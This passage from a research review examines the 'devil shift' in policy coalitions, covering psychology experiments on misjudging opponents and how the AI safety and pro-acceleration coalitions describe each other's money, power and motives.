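| Score calculated from these averages | −0.49 | −0.38 |

The score changed in the direction Smith-Walter and colleagues had predicted, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Only ten of the opponents' narratives came from after the order, so the test could easily have missed a moderate change.

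*The prospects for gun policy change following mass shootings* (Merry, 2023) examines the political response to the May 2022 shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde. Congress passed its first significant gun legislation since the 1990s, but Merry argues that political actors still perceived and responded to the problem in familiar ways. Her argument is about the response as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence of how the two sides portrayed each other.

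### Winning, losing and wanting change

The framework's traditional hypothesis is that losing coalitions use the devil shift and winning ones use the angel shift, but Kuenzler and colleagues found mixed evidence for it. The hypothesis fits a dispute over wind turbines off Cape Cod, where Shanahan and colleagues report that the winning coalition moved from the devil shift to the angel shift.

Chang and Koebele proposed a different explanation in 2020, after studying debates about school choice. According to Ksinsik's summary in *The devil-angel shift in times of crisis*, they suggest that a coalition's use of the devil shift and the angel shift depends on whether it wants reform or defends the status quo. This might matter because reformers have to explain who is causing the problem, while defenders can talk about a system that works. But defenders can also present the reformers as a threat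 to that system, so it isn't clear from this reasoning which side should vilify more.

Smith-Walter and colleagues think their results support Chang and Koebele, because the two sides' scores differed but didn't change significantly after the 2017 order. They also cite a study of fracking policy in four New York counties, where winning and losing didn't predict the coalitions' strategies as expected. But the sanctuary case is an awkward test, because local law favoured one side and the president favoured the other, so it isn't clear which side was defending the status quo.

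*Arizona Education Coalitions' Narrative Strategy in Arizona Legislative Testimony* (Bushu, 2024), however, found minimal support for either explanation in two years of testimony on bills against critical race theory. Bushu suggests the coalitions may not have been cohesive enough.

*Shaping the Scope of Conflict in Scotland's Fracking Debate* (Stephan 2019) treats supporters of fracking as the likely winners until September 2014 and opponents as the likely winners from April 2016, with a stalemate in between. In 226 newspaper articles, policy actors used mostly negative characters, and both coalitions tried to widen the conflict. Stephan suggests that uncertainty about regulation may encourage this. Newspapers may also have contributed, since journalists like conflict and are more likely to print insults than compliments.

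Coalitions adjust some parts of their stories as their chances of winning change. In *Public contestation over agricultural pollution*, Schaub (2021) studied a German dispute over fertiliser rules using newspaper articles and press releases from 2010 to 2020. Farmers' associations mostly opposed stricter rules, while environmental groups and water associations wanted them. In July 2019, the European Commission threatened Germany with a second legal action, which could have led to fines of up to €850,000 a day, and the government soon proposed stricter rules. Schaub found that both coalitions adapted their narratives as their prospects shifted. This looks like strategy, though a farmers' association that has just lost also has good reason to think its opponents are stronger than it had realised.

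Most of these studies have trouble separating the effect of a coalition's position from that of its habits. If environmentalists always want reform and always name villains, they might name villains because they want reform, or just out of habit. Ksinsik proposed a better test using Swiss scientists during the Covid-19 pandemic, whose recommendations sometimes matched the government's policy and sometimes didn't. The same group therefore defended the status quo at some times and called for change at others.

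### Emotions in the Arkansas debate

Researchers can also find the devil shift in a text without counting heroes and villains. In *Characterizing allies and opponents in gender policy debates*, Allegra Fullerton, Anna Durnová and Christopher Weible studied the debate over banning gender-affirming care in Arkansas. They compared "self" statements, in which people describe their own emotions and beliefs, with "other" statements, in which people attribute emotions and beliefs to allies or opponents.

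*Advocacy Coalitions' Diffuse and Discrete Emotion-Belief Expressions*, a related study of a Californian power line by Scheetz, Fullerton and colleagues, shows how such coding can work. For each statement, the researchers recorded who was speaking, who was supposed to feel the emotion, what the emotion was and what it was about. "I feel angry" is a "self" statement because the speaker is the one feeling the emotion, while "They feel angry" is an "other" statement. The coders identified emotions from a list of words, so they classed "residents have voiced several concerns" as fear.

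In Arkansas, coalitions tended to ascribe more negative emotions to their opponents, but ascribed positive and negative emotions to their allies about equally often. This difference wouldn't have appeared if speakers had used negative words about everyone because the subject was painful or they were angry that day. The researchers also describe two new strategies, Unifying and Acknowledging, which speakers can direct at opponents as well as allies.

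But ascribing a negative emotion to opponents isn't the same as ascribing a bad motive to them. A supporter of the ban who says that parents on the other side are frightened for their children may be sympathetic to them. Calling them hateful would be much closer to the malice dimension. The figures for allies are another reason for this caution, since people often describe their allies' fear or grief to win support for them.

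The opponents may also really have been angry or afraid. What people say about their own emotions offers a partial check. If one coalition mostly describes the other as angry, and the other mostly describes itself as worried, at least one description is misleading. This comparison is closer to a benchmark than anything in the hero and villain score, although people also choose which of their own feelings to mention in public. Scheetz and colleagues state that their method captures the emotions people express, not what they actually feel.

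### What a group says and what it believes

A text shows what a group decided to say, which adds another possible gap to the one between belief and fact:

stated − real = (stated − believed) + (believed − real)

The first gap on the right is rhetoric, and only the second is a devil shift. Suppose a coalition describes its opponents' influence in a press release, and we could somehow also find out what its leaders believe and how influential the opponents are, all on a scale from 0 to 10:

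| Stated | Believed | Real | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | Devil shift |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | Rhetoric |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | Accurate charge |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | Devil shift hidden by polite language |

The first three press releases could have identical wording. The last would lead a researcher to miss a real devil shift. This mistake seems most likely in formal settings such as legislative testimony, where speakers have reason to sound moderate.

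Checking each statement for accuracy wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a group can create a false impression from true cases. Merry argues in *Warped Narratives* that both sides of the gun debate distort it by concentrating on unusual characters and settings. Gun control groups, for example, emphasise child victims and mass shootings in suburbs. Those shootings happened, but a reader who knew only about them would have a poor idea of American gun violence.

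The differences between fundraising messages and calls to action are the best evidence here that portrayals are partly strategic, because an organisation's opinion of its opponents presumably doesn't change between two emails sent in the same week. But an organisation can choose when to mention an opponent without lying about it. A campaigner who is terrified of the gun lobby could still leave it out of a cheerful message to donors.

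A confidential survey of a coalition's leaders would separate rhetoric from belief more precisely if coders also rated the coalition's texts from the same month on the same scales. The difference between the two sets of ratings would estimate the rhetoric.

Repeating this before and after a major defeat would be better still. If the texts became harsher straight away but the leaders' confidential ratings of their opponents didn't change, the coalition would be exaggerating for effect. If the ratings became as harsh as the texts some months later, although the opponents had gained no further influence, the leaders might have started to believe their own public claims.

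## Experiments on how partisans misjudge each other, and on correcting them

Psychological experiments can supply what most policy surveys lack, a benchmark for checking how accurately each side judges the other. Researchers often ask both sides the same question, ask each side to guess the other's answer, and compare the guesses with the actual answers. Both are on the same scale, unlike in the Swiss study of exaggerated disagreement.

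In these experiments, people usually exaggerate how far apart the two sides are and how hostile their opponents feel. Telling them the truth often helps a little, but the improvement tends to fade and mostly disappears when someone disputes the correction. None of the experiments tests whether people overestimate their opponents' power.

### False polarisation

False polarisation is psychologists' term for the belief that two sides are further apart than they are. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) studied it in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, using the case of Michael Griffith, a young Black man who was hit and killed by a car in 1986 as he ran from a group of white men in the Howard Beach area of New York. They gave 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral Stanford students the same one-page account. The students then rated the truth of disputed statements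 about the case and guessed how liberals and conservatives would rate them.

On the resulting scale, 0 is the view most hostile to Griffith and 100 is the view most hostile to his pursuers.

| | Liberals' score | Conservatives' score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real average | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Liberals' guess | 69 | 32 | 37 |
| Conservatives' guess | 73 | 37 | 36 |
| Neutrals' guess | 74 | 33 | 41 |

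All three groups expected a gap at least four times as large as the real one. None of the 20 conservatives was as favourable to the pursuers as their group expected the average conservative to be.

Most of this error had little to do with being an opponent. Liberals misjudged conservatives by 22 points, but neutrals misjudged them by 21 and conservatives misjudged their own side by 17. Robinson and colleagues attribute the pattern to naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is. Someone who believes this will tend to assume that ideology shapes how anyone with a political label sees events. The students did think ideology had influenced other people, including those on their own side, more than themselves.

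Researchers who ask people only about their opponents, unlike Katz in New York, could therefore mistake a general belief about partisans for a devil shift.

The students didn't exaggerate every difference. In a separate study of abortion, Robinson and colleagues asked psychology students whether most unwanted babies would be adopted if the law restricted abortion. Fifty-seven percent of strongly pro-life students said yes, compared with 12 percent of strongly pro-choice students. Both groups guessed a slightly smaller gap. Pro-life students also guessed that 82 percent of their pro-choice classmates expected more deaths from illegal abortions, when all of them did.

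These samples are small, and some students may have pictured a typical activist even though the researchers asked about the average. But Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003), in *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*, found something similar among 78 Stanford students. Supporters and opponents of a plan to admit more minority students differed by 0.6 points on a nine-point scale from liberal to conservative, but guessed that they differed by 3.7. Only 14 students opposed the plan, so the real difference is uncertain, though it would have to be much larger to match the guess.

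### Which values people misjudge

Chambers, Baron and Inman (2006) report in *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* that people misjudge their opponents most on the values that matter most to their own side. They asked 199 University of Iowa students with strong views on abortion to rate, from −5 to +5, how far they favoured each of four values and how far a typical opponent did.

| Value | Who guessed | Guess about opponents | Opponents' real average |
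| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The value of human life | Pro-life students | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| A moral code for sexual conduct | Pro-life students | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| Women's reproductive freedom | Pro-choice students | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| Freedom from government interference | Pro-choice students | −0.5 | 1.6 |

The students underrated their opponents' support for these values by 2 to 3 points on average, but they were off by an average of only about 1 point when guessing support for the opponents' own main values. The pro-life students apparently assumed that anyone who wanted legal abortion cared little about human life, when most pro-choice students cared about it a great deal but gave priority to something else.

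Chambers and colleagues explain this by egocentrism, the habit of thinking about a conflict in terms of one's own concerns. They doubt that people simply want to think badly of their opponents, because the students readily admitted that opponents held some admirable values more strongly than they themselves did. That counts against the cognitive-balance argument, in which people protect their self-image by thinking less of the other side. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* also suggests that malice isn't the first explanation people think of.

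Chambers and colleagues also surveyed 28 Republicans, 29 Democrats and about 30 neutral students. The neutral students were more accurate than the partisans, unlike the neutrals in the Howard Beach study. Democrats underrated Republicans' support for education and social equality by 2.5 points, and neutrals by 1.5.

Neutral people may judge partisans more accurately than opponents do and still be far off. In July 2024, after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, Democrats guessed that 47 percent of Republicans thought violence against Democrats was now justified, according to More in Common's *From Our Archives*. Independents guessed 38 percent, and the actual figure was 13 percent. A researcher who used the independents' guess as the benchmark would have put the Democrats' exaggeration at 9 points instead of 34. Using neutral participants' judgments of a coalition's motives or power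 as a benchmark could hide exaggeration in the same way.

### How hostile the other side seems

People also have beliefs about what their opponents think of them, which psychologists call meta-perceptions. *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) studied these in seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 participants. Most used scenarios in which one American party tried to do something that would disadvantage the other, such as forcing a governor from the other party to disclose their taxes. Some participants guessed how much the other party would dislike such an action by their own side, while others said how much they themselves disliked one by the other party.

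People overestimated their opponents' dislike, including in a sample of 536 matched to the US population. In Lees and Cikara's statistical model, people guess about 76 out of 100 when opponents' real dislike averages 60. Participants also overestimated how much their own side would dislike what the other party did, and this accounted for a little under half of the error. The rest was specific to opponents, so this is better evidence of a distorted view of the other side than the Howard Beach study.

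The exaggeration depended on competition. When a party did something that helped its rival, 499 participants guessed the rival's reaction accurately on average. In an experiment about gender, women overestimated men's objections to changes that disadvantaged men, but men's guesses about women were not significantly wrong. Lees and Cikara note that the men may have played down their real feelings, in which case the women were more accurate than they seemed.

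People who expected more dislike were also more likely to say that the other party was deliberately obstructing the process. This belief is close to the malice dimension, but the researchers had a benchmark only for checking the guesses about dislike. Some politicians do obstruct on purpose, so the accusation could be fair even when the guess about dislike was wrong.

Much of the hostility that partisans perceive is also real. *Why partisans feel hated* surveyed a panel of Americans twice. In the first survey, Democrats and Republicans rated each other at 19 and 18 on a thermometer scale where low numbers mean dislike. Most people still thought the other party disliked them more than it did. If that mistake were corrected, they would still be right to think that the other party strongly dislikes them.

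### What a mistaken guess costs in a negotiation

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of how accurately negotiators judge each other's interests. Most negotiators began by assuming that the other party's interests were completely opposed to their own. They could make two kinds of error, and those who made one weren't especially likely to make the other.

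Negotiators make the **fixed-sum error** when they have different priorities but don't realise it. Suppose farmers and conservationists are negotiating over compensation for lost livestock and the size of a protected area. Getting everything they want on compensation is worth 80 points to the farmers and 20 to the conservationists, and these values are reversed for the protected area. If they split both issues evenly, each side gets 50 points. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 80. Neither will propose this if it thinks the other side has the same priorities as its own.

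An **incompatibility error** occurs when negotiators want the same thing on some issue and don't notice. For example, both groups might want the government to pay for electric fences but settle for half as many because each thinks it is making a concession.

Many of Thompson and Hastie's negotiators made the second error and settled for worse agreements than they could have had. Those who understood the other party's interests early earned more than those who found out late. General skill may explain some of that advantage, since good negotiators are probably better at both reading people and making deals.

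Most of the learning happened in the first few minutes. The Swedish committees showed no such quick progress, perhaps because the other side's interests are easier to discover than its power. The negotiators in the experiments also did not represent members who would object to a deal.

### Correcting the mistake

Lees and Cikara tested a correction on 1,122 people. After guessing how much the other party would dislike an action, some participants saw the real average next to their guess. They then rated the other party as about 4 points less deliberately obstructive on a 100-point scale than the other participants did (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.7). The correction lowered the rating by almost 3 points more for each additional 10 points of error in a participant's guess.

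A week later there was no detectable effect. About a quarter of the participants did not complete the follow-up, which was probably too small to detect any remaining effect. The reading task took only 60 to 90 seconds, so a lasting change in how participants saw the other party would have been a little surprising.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using local divisions in each. Both the misperception and the benefit of correcting it held broadly across countries. Druckman (2022), in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, reports that the correction worked in 25 of the 26. This is strong evidence of an immediate effect, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

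Correcting beliefs about violence had a more lasting effect. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies with 4,741 people in total. Participants overestimated the other party's support for violence by 245 to 442 percent, so if the real level were 10 out of 100, they would have guessed between about 35 and 54. Learning the real level reduced people's own support for violence by 34 percent and their willingness to take part in it by 44 percent. The effect on willingness was still present a month later.

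This is probably because people support violence partly as a defence against opponents they expect to attack first. The correction did not change how much they disliked the other party, which suggests that a correction can remove a reason for extreme tactics without making anyone friendlier. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a study in a more violent conflict, where Jewish and Arab citizens became more opposed to violence after learning that most people in the other group opposed it.

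*Overestimation of Opponents' Immorality Fuels Political Divide*, by Puryear, reports a test closer to the malice dimension of the devil shift. When 202 students and community members in the southeastern United States learned that a political opponent condemned basic moral wrongs, they became less likely to dehumanise that opponent, but only slightly more interested in joining a cross-party organisation.

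Other researchers have found that corrections do much less. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* combines 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and concludes that the evidence for corrections is weak. Its own experiments, with 2,846 people, changed Americans' beliefs about who supports the other party, what policies those people want, and whether they support undemocratic practices. These changes had no consistent effect on participants' dislike of the other party or on their own support for violence or undemocratic practices.

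The results for dislike are fairly easy to reconcile, since Mernyk and colleagues didn't find an effect on it either. The results for undemocratic practices are harder to reconcile, because Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 treatments on about 32,000 people and found that corrections were among the best at reducing support for such practices. Corrections probably have a short-term effect on closely related attitudes, but one small enough to depend on the wording and the sample.

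In the largest recent assessment, *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) examined treatments for hostility in general. They combined results for 77 treatments, some of them corrections, from 25 published studies. On average, the treatments reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three-quarters of the improvement disappeared within a week, which would leave about 1.4 points. Almost none remained after two weeks.

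The researchers then gave 3,500 people several treatments at once and more than 5,000 people repeat treatments. Neither approach produced a substantially larger or longer-lasting improvement. They measured animosity, so the results don't rule out a longer-lasting change in beliefs about opponents. Beyond Conflict's *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (2025), a guide for practitioners, argues that corrections are worth using even though their effects are short-lived. It also describes adversaries who needed years of sustained contact to see how much they had in common.

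### When someone disputes the correction

Most of these experiments present the correction unchallenged. In July 2022, Druckman tested what happens when it is challenged, using 1,384 American partisans. One group received no correction, another learned how the other party had really answered, and two more received the correction along with something that undermined it. The table shows each group's own average support for violence and undemocratic practices, from 0 to 100.

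| What people read | Partisan violence | Undemocratic practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Correction | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction and a warning that polls can be unreliable | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction and unfavourable evidence about the other party | 12.8 | 24.4 |

When the correction went unchallenged, it reduced support for violence by 40 percent, similar to what Mernyk and colleagues found. The drop was only 6 points on the scale because support was already low.

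A short paragraph about the poor record of election polls removed nearly all of this benefit, and the unfavourable evidence removed about two-thirds. Democrats, for example, read about a poll in which most Republicans said the rioters of January 6, 2021 were protecting democracy. The unfavourable evidence may have had less effect than the paragraph about polls partly because the version for Republicans, about support for protests after the police killing of George Floyd, was a weak example of violence.

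This experiment is probably more informative about policy conflicts than the ones with larger effects. A coalition that benefits from a frightening opponent has a strong incentive to question a reassuring survey, and it can do so without good counter-evidence.

### From the public to professional campaigners

Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public, who had nothing to lose professionally by misjudging their opponents. Lobbyists and campaigners know more about the other side and have more reason to judge it accurately. Three studies suggest that they exaggerate too, although none is conclusive.

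Chambers and colleagues gave their abortion questionnaire to 361 members of pro-choice advocacy groups. They saw an average disagreement of 6.3 points with pro-life people over pro-choice values, compared with 4.8 among pro-choice students. Half of the extra 1.5 points arose because the advocates held stronger views themselves, and the other half came from a harsher guess about their opponents. The researchers didn't survey pro-life advocates, so they couldn't check whether that guess was wrong for the opponents the advocates actually dealt with.

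Sherman and colleagues cite a study of traditionalist and revisionist English professors, who disagreed about which books belonged in an introductory course. The two sides agreed on far more books than they expected. Choosing these books is part of a professor's job, so a professional stake in a dispute evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate view of the other side.

Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 534 state legislators for *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*. On a 100-point scale of support for undemocratic practices, the legislators placed the other party's voters at 48, but the public's actual average was 26. Correcting this misperception lowered the legislators' own support from 11.3 to 7.8. It also reduced their dislike of the other party by about 5 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance,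 and had no significant effect on their support for violence. Only 7.8 percent of the legislators invited took part. They were also estimating the views of voters, and a legislator who misjudges voters could still understand the opponents she regularly negotiates with.

False polarisation might be smaller between organised coalitions than among the public. When people guess what the average conservative thinks, they may picture an activist and so overestimate how extreme the average view is. In a policy conflict, the opponents often are activists. In the Howard Beach study, a guess of 33 for conservatives was badly wrong for the average student, but it might have been right for someone who campaigned on the pursuers' behalf.

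Corrections would also work differently for organisations. When researchers tell a voter what the average Republican believes, the voter has little reason to suspect that Republicans coordinated their answers. An organisation knows that its opponents will read its survey answers, so it may understate what it wants to seem reasonable, or overstate it to leave room for bargaining. Its answers are therefore a weaker benchmark, and its opponents would be right to be somewhat suspicious of them.

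## What the two sides of the AI policy conflict say about each other's power and motives

No one seems to have published a survey of how people who work on AI policy judge their opponents' power or motives. The nearest studies covered other questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked 671 AI researchers about other people's concerns, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* used a survey of 129 American state legislators to study how AI policy might become partisan.

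Public statements are the next best evidence of what each side believes about the other, although people may not believe what they say in them. The statements can be partly checked against campaign finance filings, the fate of bills and the conduct of those accused, and many are true. The most doubtful are those attributing most of the push for regulation to a single company, or based on the assumption that campaign money decides the outcome.

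### Who is on each side

The AI safety coalition wants binding limits on advanced AI, and the pro-acceleration coalition opposes them as harmful to progress. In American elections, each has a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes both networks. Leading the Future, on the pro-acceleration side, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is another of its largest donors. Public First, on the safety side, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

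So people who build or invest in the most advanced AI are paying for both sides. Even OpenAI alone is hard to place on one side. Its president funds Leading the Future, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

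In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts six groups instead of two. They include left-wing populists, who care mainly about who controls AI, and right-wing populists, who have turned against data centres. Another group, AI ethics, focuses on present harms such as discrimination, and some of its members see both main coalitions as opponents.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says that "Big AI", in which it includes both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the midterm elections. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. If the total includes all of that, more than a fifth of the money went to a group that wants stricter rules for the AI industry.

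### Which side has more money

The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) sums up the aim of the AI industry's political spending as "Buy the Politicians. Control the Future of AI." Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* made an older version of this complaint from the AI safety side. It acknowledged that safety groups were spending more on advocacy than before, but argued that their spending was tiny compared with that of the technology giants.

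The filings support these complaints for some dates and not for others.

| Measure | Pro-acceleration | AI safety and allies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Super PAC spending to April 2026 | $8.15 million | $3.56 million |
| Cash held at the end of June 2026 | $31.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Spending on one New York primary | $8.1 million | About $15 million |
| Super PAC spending to 6 November 2026 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

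The first row is from an election tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The last is from Gage, who used a later version of that tracker. The cash figures, from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), somewhat exaggerate the difference because they cover only each side's main super PAC, and Public First's nonprofit had far more money than its super PAC.

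Safety campaigners could correctly complain of being outspent in April, but by November this was no longer true of election spending, even excluding the New York primary. However, the $44.4 million includes spending by left-wing populists, whose donors include teachers' unions and Democratic party supporters, so the AI safety coalition in the narrow sense spent less.

In lobbying, however, the industry does have a large and lasting advantage in access, and saying so is not an example of the devil shift. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) reports that eight of the largest technology firms, including Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and Microsoft, spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though they lobby on many subjects besides AI and some of them want some regulation.

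Spending more didn't guarantee a win for either side. The two networks' most expensive fight was the New York primary, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, quotes an early advertisement saying that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Bores lost despite Public First's larger budget. But *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them.

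In November, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost them all. The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to judge because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. Public First still called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and its leader Brad Carson said that "we showed our might". These boasts are closer to an angel shift about power than to a devil shift.

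Super PACs also have a reason to look more powerful than they are. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported a total of more than $75 million for Leading the Future. The two figures may cover different sets of groups, but an opponent who cited the larger one would be repeating Leading the Future's own claim.

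In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) argues that super PACs like Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main one, get much of their leverage in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them. Fairshake advertised that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

If that is also true of AI, the benchmark for power depends partly on the perceptions it is meant to test. Suppose ten legislators want to sponsor an AI safety bill, but six decide not to because they think Leading the Future could end their careers. Leading the Future has stopped six sponsors without spending anything, whether or not it could have beaten them. Safety campaigners who warn that AI money is about to take over Congress may be making that money more effective.

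### Which side gets its way

The record on laws and policy is mixed:

| Measure | What happened | Who got their way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047, on safety duties for developers of the largest models | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Opponents of regulation |
| A federal moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025 | Supporters of regulation |
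| The White House's AI Action Plan | The president issued it in July 2025 | Mostly the industry |
| California's SB 53, a narrower safety law | The governor signed it in September 2025 | Supporters of regulation, in part |
| New York's RAISE Act | The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes | Supporters of regulation, in part |

The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, found that much of the Action Plan echoed the industry's lobbyists and that the plan avoided AI safety. A safety network that had captured the federal government would hardly have allowed this. The industry can't simply buy policy either, since it lost a Senate vote by 99 to 1. However, the list leaves out bills that nobody introduced because they had no chance, and the influence that keeps bills from being proposed probably favours the industry.

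In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Anthropic had some influence, since it had endorsed SB 53, but Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had also enacted AI laws. In *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attributed the defeat to a much broader coalition than before.

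Later events make Sacks's claim look even weaker. In November 2026, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, mostly over issues such as electricity bills that have little to do with Anthropic's concerns. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data centre buildout. If Sacks meant his statement literally, it is a good candidate for a devil shift about power.

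People outside the two main coalitions have made a similar claim about safety groups. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that worries about human extinction became the main focus in 2023 and often drew attention away from existing harms. That was a reasonable description of 2023, when the British government organised an international summit on AI safety, but it would fit the Action Plan two years later poorly.

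### How far apart their beliefs are

On the chance of an AI catastrophe, the two sides really do disagree a great deal.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a structured debate between 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither moved much towards the other. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the results as a study of the limits of this kind of exercise.

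The two groups were much closer on the broader question of how likely AI is to cause severe harm in the next thousand years, counting a collapse in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The concerned group said 40 percent and the sceptics 30. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm could come and how complete it could be.

A gap this size can explain a lot of conflict without any malice. Suppose a licensing rule would cut the risk by a tenth. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent would give the rule a 2 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, while someone who puts it at 0.12 percent would give it a chance of about 1 in 8,300. The second person may oppose the rule and still care about human survival. But with 8 billion people alive, even a 1 in 8,300 chance of saving them all amounts to saving nearly a million on average, so the second person must also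 think that the rule would have serious downsides or wouldn't work.

These forecasters were not lobbyists, and AI has advanced a lot since 2023, so the gap may be different now. A later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found a smaller version of the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.9 on the statement that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, while academics and engineers averaged around 3. But all three groups tended to disagree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and only 17 percent of participants agreed.

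If AI experts resemble the activists on each side, people would be most likely to exaggerate their disagreement on questions like the last one. A safety campaigner may be right to assume that the other side thinks catastrophe very unlikely, but is probably wrong to assume that most of them think safety research is worthless.

### Capture, fear and greed

Accusations about motives are harder to check. The table sets four common ones beside what the accused have said and done.

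| Accusation | Stated position | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic wants regulation that protects it from competitors | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so its developers need binding rules | Sells advanced AI, endorsed SB 53 and pays for campaigns for regulation |
| Safety groups spread fear they don't feel | The risk of catastrophe is real and may be near | Concerned experts also gave high estimates in a forecasting study |
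| Leading the Future's donors are greedy | Light regulation spreads AI's benefits and keeps America ahead of China | Invest in or run AI companies, and openly oppose state AI laws |
| OpenAI's leaders are indifferent to human survival | Powerful AI should stay under human control | Altman lobbied against a safety provision, but later backed calls for caution |

The accusation of fear-mongering looks the weakest, at least if it means that the fear is insincere. The concerned forecasters were not promoting a bill, and they still put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. Many people in the AI safety coalition are plainly afraid, although the forecasters could be badly wrong and a campaign group could exaggerate beyond what its own staff believe.

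Both sides accuse each other of regulatory capture, but critics of Anthropic mean rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't, while critics of the industry mean weak rules or none. Researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

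*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation drifts towards what concentrated industries want because they have more resources than the general public and more interest in the outcome. Industry could capture a safety law this way even if the law's supporters were entirely sincere, so the details of a law are better evidence of capture than its supporters' character. SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would be an ineffective way to keep start-ups out of the market.

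The donors have a financial interest, but that doesn't prove they are greedy. Andreessen and Horowitz would gain from light regulation whether they were cynical or sincerely thought AI would make everyone richer. Similarly, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed industry affiliations. Readers can check those affiliations, but they can only guess whether the affiliations changed anyone's argument.

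Altman's record is the hardest to interpret. AI Now points out that he told Congress regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. This is good evidence that he had not stated his full position publicly, but not that he doesn't care whether humanity survives. He may have thought the provision was useless, or that OpenAI would be a safer leader than its competitors.

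People don't always attribute disagreement to bad motives. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 study cataloguing the arguments speakers make about AI risk, includes six speakers who blamed delays in AI safety on complacency and denial. One speaker attributed talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status. Complacency is a less serious charge than malice, though people don't tend to describe themselves as complacent or malicious.

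### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

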